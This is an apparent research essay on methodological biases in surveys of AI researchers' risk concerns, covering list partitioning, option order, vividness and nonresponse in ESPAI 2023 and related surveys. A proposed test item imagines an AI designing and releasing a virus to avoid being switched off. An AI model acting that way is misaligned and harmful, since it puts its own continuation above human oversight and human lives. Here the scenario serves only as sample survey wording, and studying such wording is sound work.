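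The individual answers suggest otherwise. Under the formula, a respondent with a pull of 0.5 can't give any of six options less than 8.3%, even one they consider impossible. But 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so their pull was at most 0.3 (0.3 × 16.7% = 5%). If everyone's pull were 0.3, a gap of three percentage points between the highest and lowest means for the named scenarios would correspond to a gap of only about four points in what people believed. So the averages are probably close mainly because researchers disagreed and their differences cancelled out.

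The 50% for misalignment still depends on the list. Suppose a researcher believes misalignment deserves 50% and has a pull of 0.3. With three misalignment scenarios out of six options, the researcher's answers for those three add up to 50%. If the surveyors had merged the three into one entry, leaving four options, the same researcher would have given misalignment 42.5%. Misalignment would still have come first by a wide margin. The formula also leaves out the unpacking effect, which could have raised the total further because the list described misalignment in three ways.

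A split-ballot test could measure the pull directly. Half the respondents would get the three misalignment scenarios separately, and the other half would get one entry covering all three. If the answers reflect only belief, the total for misalignment should be the same in both groups. If respondents divide the total equally among the entries, it should be 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. A gap of 12.5 points would mean a pull of about 0.5. The surveyors would need many more than 75 people, though, because opinions on AI catastrophes vary so much that chance could produce a gap of several points.

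"Other" had the highest median and mean, even though the fault-tree experiment suggests that people give such options too little probability. The researchers must have thought that the five named scenarios left out a lot. Some of them described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. But "other" combines many dangers, so ranking first doesn't show that any one of them is likelier than superintelligence or war.

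### Which option comes first

The order of the options can affect an answer even when the options are well chosen. People who read a list tend to favour options near the top, while people who hear one tend to favour those near the end. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) explains both tendencies by how much thought each option gets. Readers consider the first options with a fresh mind, and many stop once they find an acceptable one. Listeners have little time to think about an early option before the interviewer reads out the next, so they remember the last ones best.

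Krosnick and Alwin tested the theory in the 1984 General Social Survey by giving respondents a written list of desirable qualities in a child in one of two orders. People were more likely to pick a quality as one of the three most important when it was near the top. The effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, so AI researchers may be less prone to it. But they may also be in a hurry to finish a long survey, and so read the first few options more carefully than the rest.

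A small number of careless respondents can determine which risk source ranks first. Suppose 100 people each choose one risk source from a written list. Eighty choose carefully, and the other 20 pick the first option.

| Risk source | Careful choices | Misuse at the top | Misalignment at the top | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | **28** | **48** | 28 | **33** |
| Misalignment | 26 | 26 | **46** | 31 |
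| Structural risk | 16 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Accident | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

When respondents rate each scenario instead of choosing between them, the first one they see can still influence how they use the scale. Someone who sees a deepfake first and rates it an "extreme concern" has no higher rating left for an engineered virus, whereas someone who sees the virus first may rate deepfakes only a "substantial concern".

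It isn't clear whether AI Impacts shuffled the eleven scenarios in ESPAI 2023. Grace and colleagues mention "further randomization (not shown), within some question blocks", which may or may not include the concern question. Their chart sorts the scenarios by result, so it doesn't show the order respondents saw. If the order was fixed, an effect of two or three points could have changed the ranking of the scenarios at 73%, 73% and 71%. It would have taken an effect of more than seven points to put manipulation ahead of false information.

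The published ESPAI results don't compare different orders of the scenarios, so they can't show how large the effect of order was. A test of option order with AI risks may exist elsewhere. Without one, the best evidence comes from lists on other subjects, such as the qualities of children.

### What respondents read beforehand

An earlier question can affect answers to later ones by bringing certain dangers to mind or by giving respondents something to compare later risks with. Someone who has just estimated the chance of human extinction may find deepfakes trivial, or may feel more worried about AI in general and rate every risk higher.

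Question order probably had little effect on the ESPAI concern ratings, because AI Impacts asked for them before any question mentioned extinction. It could have affected answers to the later extinction questions, because the people who had rated the scenarios had already read about eleven dangers, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals.

AI Impacts chose at random who would get the concern question, and everyone could get a question about extinction later. Anyone with the anonymised answers could therefore test whether rating the eleven scenarios first changed people's extinction estimates, by comparing those who had rated them with those who hadn't. The general extinction question had 1,321 answers, or about 660 in each group. With a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so a gap of more than 2.5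 points would probably not be due to chance.

The order of the questions also matters for comparisons between years. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions between 2022 and 2023 and added new ones, including the concern question. Over that period, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the means on the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed. The concern question may have contributed to the drop, if reading about everyday dangers first made extinction seem more remote, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Only half the respondents got that question, so their mean would have had to fall to about 4% while everyone else's stayed at 14%. A change in opinion or in the position of other questions may explain more of the drop.

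### How to make the list fairer

The easiest remedy is to show each respondent the options in a random order. In the example with 20 careless respondents, this gives every source about five of their votes, which restores the correct ranking. But random order doesn't make those 20 answers more informative, and it can't correct a list that leaves out a danger or describes it twice. Surveyors should also record the order each person saw, so they can measure its effect without collecting more data.

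Listing the same number of entries for each source would give each the same number of chances to come first. If respondents divide a total among the entries, their tendency to give equal shares would then affect every source in the same way. It would still make the sources look more alike than respondents believe they are, but it couldn't reverse their order if it were equally strong in everyone. If its strength varies, people with firm opinions have more influence on the averages. There is also no natural number of entries. Structural risk may come in more forms than misalignment, and two entries of equal length can differ greatly in how much they cover.

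An "other" option works better if every respondent has to give it a share of the total. In ESPAI 2023, respondents could add a danger themselves, but few did. In the 2020 survey, "other" was one of the options that shared the total, and it got the largest share. Unless surveyors ask what people had in mind, they can't assign these answers to a risk source. Even when everyone has to give "other" a share, the fault-tree experiment suggests that the share will be too small.

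Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates still depended on the number of possibilities, even though someone who is unsure could avoid the pull towards equal shares by giving a wide range.

Best-worst choice sets avoid several problems with ratings and long lists. The surveyor shows a few dangers at a time, and respondents pick the one that worries them most and the one that worries them least. Nobody can call everything an extreme concern, and the surveyor can vary the position of each danger from set to set. For ESPAI's eleven scenarios, eleven sets of five would be enough for each scenario to appear five times, and exactly twice with every other scenario. A scenario's score is the number of times a respondent picks it as most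 worrying minus the number of times they pick it as least worrying, so it runs from −5 to 5.

This method takes longer, because it requires 22 choices instead of eleven ratings, and near-duplicates still lower each other's scores. A respondent who worries most about false information, and almost as much about the manipulation of public opinion, would choose false information as the most worrying danger in all five of its sets. They would choose manipulation in only three of its five sets, because the other two also contain false information. If the surveyor replaced false information with an unrelated, milder danger, the respondent would choose manipulation in all five. The scores also show only which dangers worry people more than others. Someone who finds all eleven trivial can have the same scores as someone who finds them all terrifying, so the surveyor should add at least one ordinary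 concern rating.

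## Vivid or abstract descriptions of the same danger

Some dangers may be easier to picture than others, even on a well-balanced list in random order. A vivid description gives the reader a particular event to imagine, such as a terrorist releasing a virus at an airport, while an abstract one only names the type of event, such as "misuse of AI". The wording of ESPAI 2023 gives less support than one might expect to the idea that vividness explains why misuse ranked above misalignment in that survey. Vividness could still be the explanation, because one of the misuse scenarios mentions engineered viruses, while misalignment is hard to describe without talking about goals.

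### The virus item and the wrong-goals items

The table breaks down the wording in Grace and colleagues' chart for the item on dangerous groups and both items on AI systems with the wrong goals.

| Start of the item | Example | Result named | Place by "extreme" | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools" | "engineered viruses" | None | 5 | 73% |
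| "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right" | "it develops and uses powerful …" | "causing a catastrophe" | 7 | Over 30% |
| "AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful" | None | "reduce the role of humans in making decisions" | 10 | Over 30% |

The chart cuts off the example in the second item, but the missing word is probably "weapons". So one of the two misalignment items also has a concrete example, and unlike the virus item, it mentions a catastrophe. Only the item about decisions fits the usual contrast between vivid misuse and abstract misalignment. "Engineered viruses" is a concrete example but not a very vivid one, because the item doesn't describe anyone releasing a virus or dying from it.

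Only one of the scenarios without a published share passed 50%, so at least one of the wrong-goals items must trail the virus item by 23 points or more. The other could have any share from just over 30% to 71%.

Two other items on the list include examples: the one on false information mentions deepfakes, and the one on biased AI mentions hiring. The four items with examples ranked first, fifth, sixth and seventh, for an average rank of 4.75. The seven without examples averaged 6.7. This is weak evidence that examples raise concern, because if examples had no effect and the surveyors had added them to four items at random, those four would average 4.75 or better about one time in five. The items ranked second, third and fourth, on public opinion, authoritarian rulers and inequality, have no examples.

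The virus item also differs from the wrong-goals items in several ways that have nothing to do with vividness:

| | Dangerous groups | Catastrophe from badly set goals | Smaller role in decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culprit | People who mean harm | Nobody means harm | Nobody means harm |
| Familiarity | Terrorism and pandemics have happened | No AI system has caused such a catastrophe | People already leave some decisions to software |
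| AI it requires | A system that helps people make dangerous tools | A "powerful" system | "Very powerful" systems |
| Severity | Depends on what the groups do with the tools | A catastrophe | Possibly no deaths |

Most of these differences could make respondents more concerned about the virus item. They may find a human enemy more believable than a machine with a strange goal. They may also expect AI to give dangerous groups useful help well within the survey's thirty-year limit, but expect very powerful systems to arrive only towards the end of it. The virus item also requires less, since a group only has to make a dangerous tool, whereas the catastrophe has to happen. The catastrophe item's greater severity, however, should raise its rating.

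Suppose 48% of respondents rated the catastrophe item a substantial or extreme concern, 25 points below the virus item. Vividness could account for 20 of those points and timing for the other five. Or vividness could account for none, with the human culprit and the timing adding 30 points to the gap and the severity of the catastrophe subtracting five. Both explanations fit the same 25-point gap, so the gap alone can't be used to tell which is right.

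### What psychologists know about vividness

The main reason to expect vivid wording to matter is availability, the tendency to judge things more common or likely when examples come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people a recording of 39 names. Some recordings named 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others named 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names had more names. If deepfakes come to mind more easily than badly specified goals, people may similarly overestimate how likely deepfakes are to do harm.

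Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that people would pay more for insurance when it named a frightening cause. On average, they offered about $14 for flight insurance that covered only terrorism and about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause. Others offered about $10 for cover against mechanical failure alone. Together, the two narrow policies would bring in about twice as much as the broad one, even though they cover less. But as with the conjunction fallacy, the experiment changed which cause people thought about as well as how vividly they pictured it. People may have offered more because the single word "terrorism" reminded them of a danger they had forgotten.

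In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed experiments that changed only the vividness of a message and concluded that the effect on people's judgements was weak, if it existed at all. They suggested that vividness may matter mainly when vivid and dull material compete for attention. This could happen in a survey, where a hurried respondent may pay more attention to "deepfakes" than to the abstract item below it.

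Later reviews that combined many experiments give no reason to expect a large effect. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Allen and Preiss, 1997) found that statistics persuaded people slightly more than stories, with a correlation of about 0.1. That is roughly the difference between persuading 55 people out of 100 and persuading 45. However, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling and colleagues, 2020) found that stories can do better than statistics when people are emotionally involved, for instance because the threat is severe. An AI catastrophe could be such a threat. But neither result gives a good estimate for survey questions, because stories differ from statistics in more than vividness, and persuading someone of a claim isn't the same as raising their concern.

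Respondents also bring mental pictures that the surveyor can't control. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news coverage in 27 countries and found that societal risks got the most attention. Existential risks came fifth out of six types, ahead of only environmental risks. People who follow the news may therefore find everyday harms easier to imagine, even if a survey describes every danger equally vividly. However, AI researchers also get information from many other places, and news outlets may cover the risks their readers already worry about.

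Abstract dangers can also rank high without vivid wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 21.6% of the 272 experts put "loss of consensus reality" among their top three concerns. Only about one more person (22.1%) chose disinformation, although it is much easier to picture.

### Two questions from ESPAI

The closest thing to a vividness test in ESPAI 2023 is the split ballot on safety research, in which only one group saw a fifth example of such research. The four examples that both groups saw were making AI systems easier to interpret, long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and policy research. The fifth was "developing methodologies to identify, measure, and mitigate biases in AI models". Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was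 not significant.

This test had 1,329 respondents, enough to rule out all but small effects. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error was 2 / √1,329 = 0.055 standard deviations, so the true difference was probably no more than about 0.14 standard deviations. One standard deviation was about one step on the five-step scale from "much less" to "much more", so the extra example probably moved the average answer by no more than a seventh of a step.

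But the test is weak evidence about vividness, because the added example is as dry as the other four. A fifth example may also matter less than a first one, and respondents already knew about bias in AI. Including bias may have led some respondents to give safety research a higher priority and others a lower one, which would leave the average unchanged. The question was also about research in general, not particular dangers.

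ESPAI's question about Stuart Russell's argument was more vivid. According to AI Impacts, respondents first read that a system may set variables left out of its objective, including some that people care about, to extreme values. They then read a comparison to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. After reading this, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

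This result shows that many researchers take misalignment seriously after reading an explanation of it, but not that the explanation changed their minds. Everyone read the same text, so we don't know how many would have given those answers without it. The text combines an argument with vivid images, so even a comparison with people who hadn't read it couldn't separate their effects. Respondents also didn't read a similar passage about misuse, and an even higher share might have taken that risk seriously if they had.

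Three answer options began with "yes" and two with "no", which may also have helped raise the share of respondents choosing a "yes" to 86%. People may also feel they should agree with an argument they have just read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* says its audience may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after a talk arguing that AI is an existential threat, and that anonymous polling reduces such pressure but can't remove it. AI researchers reading a paragraph alone at a computer probably felt less pressure than that audience.

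A small change would have made the Russell question a useful test of vividness. Half the respondents could have read only the argument about variables, and the other half only the story of King Midas with a sentence connecting it to AI. If the second group had rated the problem as more important, vividness would have been a plausible reason.

### Experiments with the public

The largest study of how descriptions of AI risk affect the public is *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less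 concerned about immediate harms. Overall, people remained much more concerned about the immediate harms.

These headlines therefore changed how worried people were without changing which kind of danger ranked first. This suggests that a large gap in concern between dangers can persist after people read alarming headlines, though a small gap might not. The headlines came before the questions, so the experiment tested the effect of recent reading about AI rather than the wording of each item. Alarming headlines also differ from headlines about benefits in what they claim, not just in how vivid they are.

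*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller experiment that did vary the descriptions of the dangers. In this October 2025 survey, published by Clearer Thinking, 403 Americans rated the same 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). A random 200 of them read only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The other 203 also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to ask a parent for money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

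I think the data are too imprecise to support Travis M.'s conclusion that giving participants more detail is unlikely to skew surveys of AI concern much. Three quarters of participants had an average rating above 2, and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.18 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.3. An effect of 0.3 on a few items could change the ranking, because many neighbouring items were too close to separate reliably.

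An average over 16 items can also hide changes in their order. If the extra detail had raised concern about four items by 0.56 points each and not affected the other twelve, the average would still have risen by 0.14, and those four could have overtaken several others. To check, we would need each item's average rating in each group.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect from this test. Many of the short definitions were already concrete, mentioning deepfakes, faked voices and weaponised drones. Some of the long descriptions included reassuring details. The one on biased AI ends with the point that human biases may be harder to detect and fix, and the one on AI suffering begins with the caveat that, as far as we know, AI systems aren't conscious. Each person also saw either all the long descriptions or none, so vivid and dull items never competed for attention, which is when Taylor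 and Thompson would most expect an effect.

Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable opinions, since 74% reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. Another suggestion is that they were too concerned for the extra detail to add much, but their median concern was 2.63 out of 4, which left plenty of room for an increase.

The overall ranking suggests that a frightening description isn't enough to put a danger first. Superintelligence came thirteenth out of 16, although half the participants had read that a superintelligence going wrong "could mean the end of all life on earth". AI misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. The list didn't include engineered viruses, so the ranking can't show whether the public would place them above misalignment.

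### A two-by-two test

A better test would vary the risk source and the vividness separately while keeping the harm and the time limit the same. This requires an abstract and a vivid text for both misuse and misalignment, four in total. Each vivid text could be the abstract one with two extra sentences.

| Risk source | Abstract version | Added in the vivid version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Within the next thirty years, people use an AI system to do harm on purpose, and at least ten million people die. | For example, a terrorist group asks the system to design a virus and releases it at an airport. Within weeks, hospitals are turning patients away. |
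| Misalignment | Within the next thirty years, an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and at least ten million people die. | For example, the system designs a virus to stop its makers from switching it off, and tricks a courier into releasing it at an airport. Within weeks, hospitals are turning patients away. |

The words "for example" make the vivid version describe the same event as the abstract one. Without them, the vivid version would describe a narrower event, so respondents would have good reason to find it less likely.

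Each respondent would read one randomly chosen text and rate how much concern it deserves, using the four ESPAI answers. The table shows six invented patterns of results, given as the percentage of respondents who answer "substantial" or "extreme".

| Pattern | Misuse, abstract | Misuse, vivid | Misalignment, abstract | Misalignment, vivid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only vividness matters | 50 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
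| Only the source matters | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Both matter | 55 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Vividness raises only misalignment | 65 | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| Vividness lowers misalignment | 65 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Neither matters | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In a survey that describes misuse vividly and misalignment abstractly, misuse could lead by 15 points for either of two reasons. The gap could come entirely from the difference in vividness, with people equally concerned about both risks. It could also come entirely from greater concern about misuse, in which case misuse would lead by 15 points in any wording and surveyors wouldn't need to worry much about vividness.

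If both the risk source and the vividness of its description matter, the same uneven survey, with misuse described vividly and misalignment abstractly, would show 70% for misuse and 40% for misalignment. Half of that 30-point gap would come from the wording. Reversing the descriptions would produce a tie at 55%, although misuse leads by 15 points whenever the two are described equally vividly.

In the fourth pattern, people can imagine a terrorist without help but need an example to see how misalignment could kill anyone. Misuse then leads by 20 points when all the items are abstract, and the two sources tie when all the items are vivid. Making the descriptions equally vivid wouldn't produce a single correct ranking, so the surveyor should publish both results. The example may have taught the researchers who read it something relevant, or it may simply have frightened them.

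The fifth pattern could appear if the story sounds like science fiction. Respondents might judge how believable the courier is and forget he is only an example. If neither the source nor the vividness matters, the gap in ESPAI probably came from something this test holds constant, such as the severity of the harm or how easily the scenario could come true.

In the fourth and fifth patterns, vividness affects answers about misuse and misalignment differently, which is harder to detect than a simple gap. Even with 500 people per text, the two effects would have to differ by about nine percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

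Even when the texts are matched, respondents may think ten million deaths within thirty years are far more likely from misuse than from misalignment. After the concern rating, the surveyor should therefore ask how likely the event is and how easily the respondent could picture it. If the vivid version makes the event easier to picture and raises concern without changing the stated probability, that would suggest emotion is responsible. If the stated probability also rises, the vivid version may have reminded people of a way the harm could happen.

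A third version of each text would help to separate these explanations. It would add only a dry phrase, such as "for example, by means of an engineered virus". If this version raised concern as much as the full story did, the airport and the hospitals would add nothing to the effect of mentioning the virus. This version would also be the closest to the ESPAI item on dangerous groups.

The surveyor needs several stories for each source, because respondents may react to a detail in one of them, such as the courier. One story could involve a virus and another a power cut, and the surveyor could check whether the pattern holds for all of them. Another group should rate both sources, with one described vividly and the other abstractly. If vividness has a larger effect in this group than among people who read a single text, competition for attention is probably part of the reason.

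Surveyors who can't run such a test can at least make their items more alike. They can give every danger an example of about the same length, or omit examples altogether, and state the same minimum harm for each. For the ESPAI list, making the use of examples consistent would mean adding them to seven items or removing them from four.

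## Who answered, who did not, and how much that could change

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached for ESPAI 2023 didn't respond. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the survey has nonresponse bias, and its ranking of AI risks could be wrong for the field as a whole, even if the questions were carefully worded.

### The samples

| Survey | Who received an invitation | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
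| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues in 2022 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at the same venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 kept | 10% |
| UCL survey | Authors of AI papers on a preprint server | Roughly 100,000, if the rate is right | 4,260 kept | 4%, according to Katja Grace |
| 2020 scenario survey | AI safety and governance specialists, chosen by employer | 135 | 75 | 56% |

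A response rate depends on who is counted as invited. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but emails to 1,607 of those addresses failed to deliver. The 2,778 respondents are 15% of the people with working addresses and 13% of all the names. Portfolio gives the number of addresses invited in 2024 but not how many failed. If 8% did, as in 2023, the response rate for that round was closer to 11%.

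The 4% for the UCL survey comes from Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts, where she also criticises the UCL team for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. But AI Impacts dropped 23% of its own responses in 2024 because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Whether an exclusion makes a sample better or worse depends on the reason for it, so the percentage alone is a weak criticism.

AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. By that standard, a 15% response rate is normal or even good. But a normal rate doesn't rule out a large bias, since the other surveys may have been biased too.

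Some people also never get an invitation, so reminders and payments can't reach them. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The choice of venues seems to matter less. When AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues answered similarly to those from the original two. That comparison leaves out anyone who doesn't publish at any of the six.

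### Why 56% isn't better than 15%

The 2020 survey has by far the highest response rate in the table but is the least representative of AI researchers in general. A response rate measures only the share of invited people who answered, so it can be high even when the people invited don't represent the wider field well.

Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,000 specialise in safety. Misalignment is the top worry of 40% of the specialists and 10% of the others, so the true figure for the field is 11.5%. One surveyor invites only 135 specialists. Another invites everyone, but specialists are about twice as likely to respond.

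| | Invited | Answers | Response rate | Name misalignment | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists only | 135 | 75 | **56%** | 40% | 28.5 points |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 3,000 (300 specialists) | 15% | 13% | **1.5 points** |

The survey with the lower response rate gives a far more accurate picture of AI researchers' views, even though it overrepresents specialists. The 2020 survey was meant to find out what specialists thought, and 56% is a good result for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to cite that survey as the view of AI researchers.

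Interviews can be even more selective than surveys. SMARTmania reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another, Neel Nanda, at no less than 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are useful for learning how insiders reason, but an average of the interviewees' estimates would be a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

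### Who didn't answer ESPAI 2023

To look for nonresponse bias, Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. They used public information to work out, as well as they could, each person's gender, region, employer type, citation count and the year they started their PhD.

The published results use two different baselines. The figures for industry and women compare each group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents, while the other two compare a group's chance of responding with the average. The last column converts all four into approximate response rates, assuming an overall rate of 15%.

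| Group | Published result | Approximate response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | 13% |

The paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, but industry researchers were about a third less likely to respond than average. The lower response rate among women is less certain, because only about one in ten people in either sample was a woman. The shortfall among the 369 respondents is about 15 women, just under two standard errors.

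These gaps would matter if the missing groups had different opinions. On the extinction questions, industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5%. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so more responses from Asia would have raised the overall estimates slightly. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there are too few of them to change the total much. More senior researchers gave similar answers to respondents as a whole. Of those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

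The check sorts people by career and demographics, but two professors of the same age, gender and country can still disagree about AI. It compares groups on when they expect very capable AI to arrive and how badly they think things could go. Grace and colleagues don't report whether industry researchers, women or people in Asia would rank the eleven scenarios differently.

People could also skip individual questions, but on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding free-text, demographic and follow-up questions.

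### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics suspect that people who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, while people who find the idea silly ignore the survey. There are examples of both. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined to take part because of how the questions treated extinction. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people working on AI safety probably respond more often, and that a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. The dispute is over how much this changes the results.

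Grace's first defence is that most people couldn't tell what the survey was about. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, which gave people a reason to respond even if the subject didn't interest them. In a pilot, the group offered money had a substantially higher response rate than the group offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the payment to everyone.

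The invitation wasn't completely neutral, because it named some of the team and linked to earlier rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues accept that researchers were increasingly likely to recognise it. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations had response rates of 8% to 9% before further reminders. She adds that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

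Grace also points out that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. If questions about extinction put many people off, more of them should have quit when they reached one. This argument is weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished.

She works through the worst case for those who dropped out or skipped questions in 2023. Even if they were all the least worried people in the sample, the median on the extinction questions would still be 5%. The same method can't help with people who never responded, because there are so many of them that the true median would be 0% if they would all have answered 0%.

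Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so researchers already deeply worried about AI can't be a large part of the sample. The best evidence that they don't drive the headline median of 5% on the extinction questions is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median. But these respondents also chose to take part, and researchers who had thought just as little and ignored the invitation may be more sceptical. Equal medians can also hide differences in the higher answers, which have a large effect on the mean.

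### The figures on people who had thought more

People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts gave higher extinction estimates, with a median of 9%. The journal version of the paper also contains a much more dramatic comparison, but it isn't safe to quote because two of the tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, but if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

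The 71% also conflicts with the overall result. It would mean that about 790 people in the group that had thought more gave 10% or more, which with the 211 in the group that had thought less makes 1,001. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,028 people, gave such answers. That leaves at most 27 among the remaining 970 or so, most of whom had presumably given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. It is hard to believe that the share was 71% in one group, 34% in another and only 3% among the people in between. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same two tables, so the problem dates back to at least January 2024.

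The weaker finding, a median of 9% against 5%, fits other evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Grace and colleagues note that learning about the subject may make people more worried, or that worried people may be more likely to read about it, but they can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, if interested people are more worried and respond more often, the estimates will be too high.

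If researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe were more likely to respond, that bias would push the ranking of risk sources away from the order ESPAI found. For example, if a quarter of researchers were worried and responded three times as often as the rest, they would make up half of the respondents.

| | Share of researchers | Response rate | Lead of false information over misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
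| Worried researchers | 25% | 30% | 10 points |
| Other researchers | 75% | 10% | 30 points |
| Everyone who responds | – | 15% | 20 points |
| All researchers | 100% | – | **25 points** |

The worried researchers make up half of the responses, so the survey understates the lead of false information. If the critics are right about who responds to ESPAI, the misalignment scenarios should rank even lower than seventh and tenth. Nonresponse could explain their low ranks only if people worried about misalignment were less likely to respond. That could be true of staff at AI companies, who responded less often than academics, but only if they worry more about misalignment.

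### How far nonrespondents would have to disagree

We can calculate how different the nonrespondents' views would have to be to reverse a ranking. Let r be the response rate, g the lead of danger A over danger B among respondents, and h its lead among nonrespondents. The lead among everyone invited is

r × g + (1 − r) × h.

The order reverses if nonrespondents favour B by more than rg / (1 − r).

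In ESPAI 2023, false information led dangerous groups by 13 points (86% to 73%) among the 2,778 people who responded, 15% of those invited. The order for everyone invited would reverse if dangerous groups led by more than 0.15 × 13 / 0.85 = 2.3 points among the 15,681 who didn't respond. A lead of that size is about 361 people, which would cancel the 13-point lead among respondents.

The result is less fragile than the 2.3-point figure suggests. Respondents lean 13 points one way, so for nonrespondents to lean 2.3 points the other way, the two groups would have to differ by 15.3 points. The table gives the required lean and the total difference for four comparisons.

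| Comparison in ESPAI 2023 | Lead among respondents | Opposite lean needed | Total difference needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False information over manipulation of opinion | 7 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| False information over dangerous groups | 13 | 2.3 | 15.3 |
| Dangerous groups over the lower-rated misalignment scenario | At least 23 | At least 4.1 | At least 27.1 |
| Dangerous groups over inequality | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

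Two groups can differ by 15 points. When the UCL team gave AI researchers a list of harms from a survey of the British public, false news led the use of personal data without consent by 12 points among researchers but trailed it by 4 among the public, a difference of 16 points. So for dangerous groups to overtake false information, the researchers who ignored ESPAI would have to differ from those who responded about as much as the British public differed from AI researchers on those two harms. This comparison is only a rough guide because the harms and the format were different. It suggests that ordinary nonresponse would not reverse false information's lead over dangerous groups, but might reverse its two-point lead over inequality.

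The shortage of industry researchers alone couldn't reverse the larger leads. Suppose that 30% of nonrespondents work in industry, which would make the share among respondents 18.3%. For the lead of false information over dangerous groups to differ by 15.3 points between respondents and nonrespondents, it would have to be 131 points lower in industry than elsewhere. If the lead were 30 points among academics, it would have to be −101 points in industry, which is impossible because a lead can't fall below −100. A gap of about 20 points between industry and academia would be enough to reverse the two-point lead.

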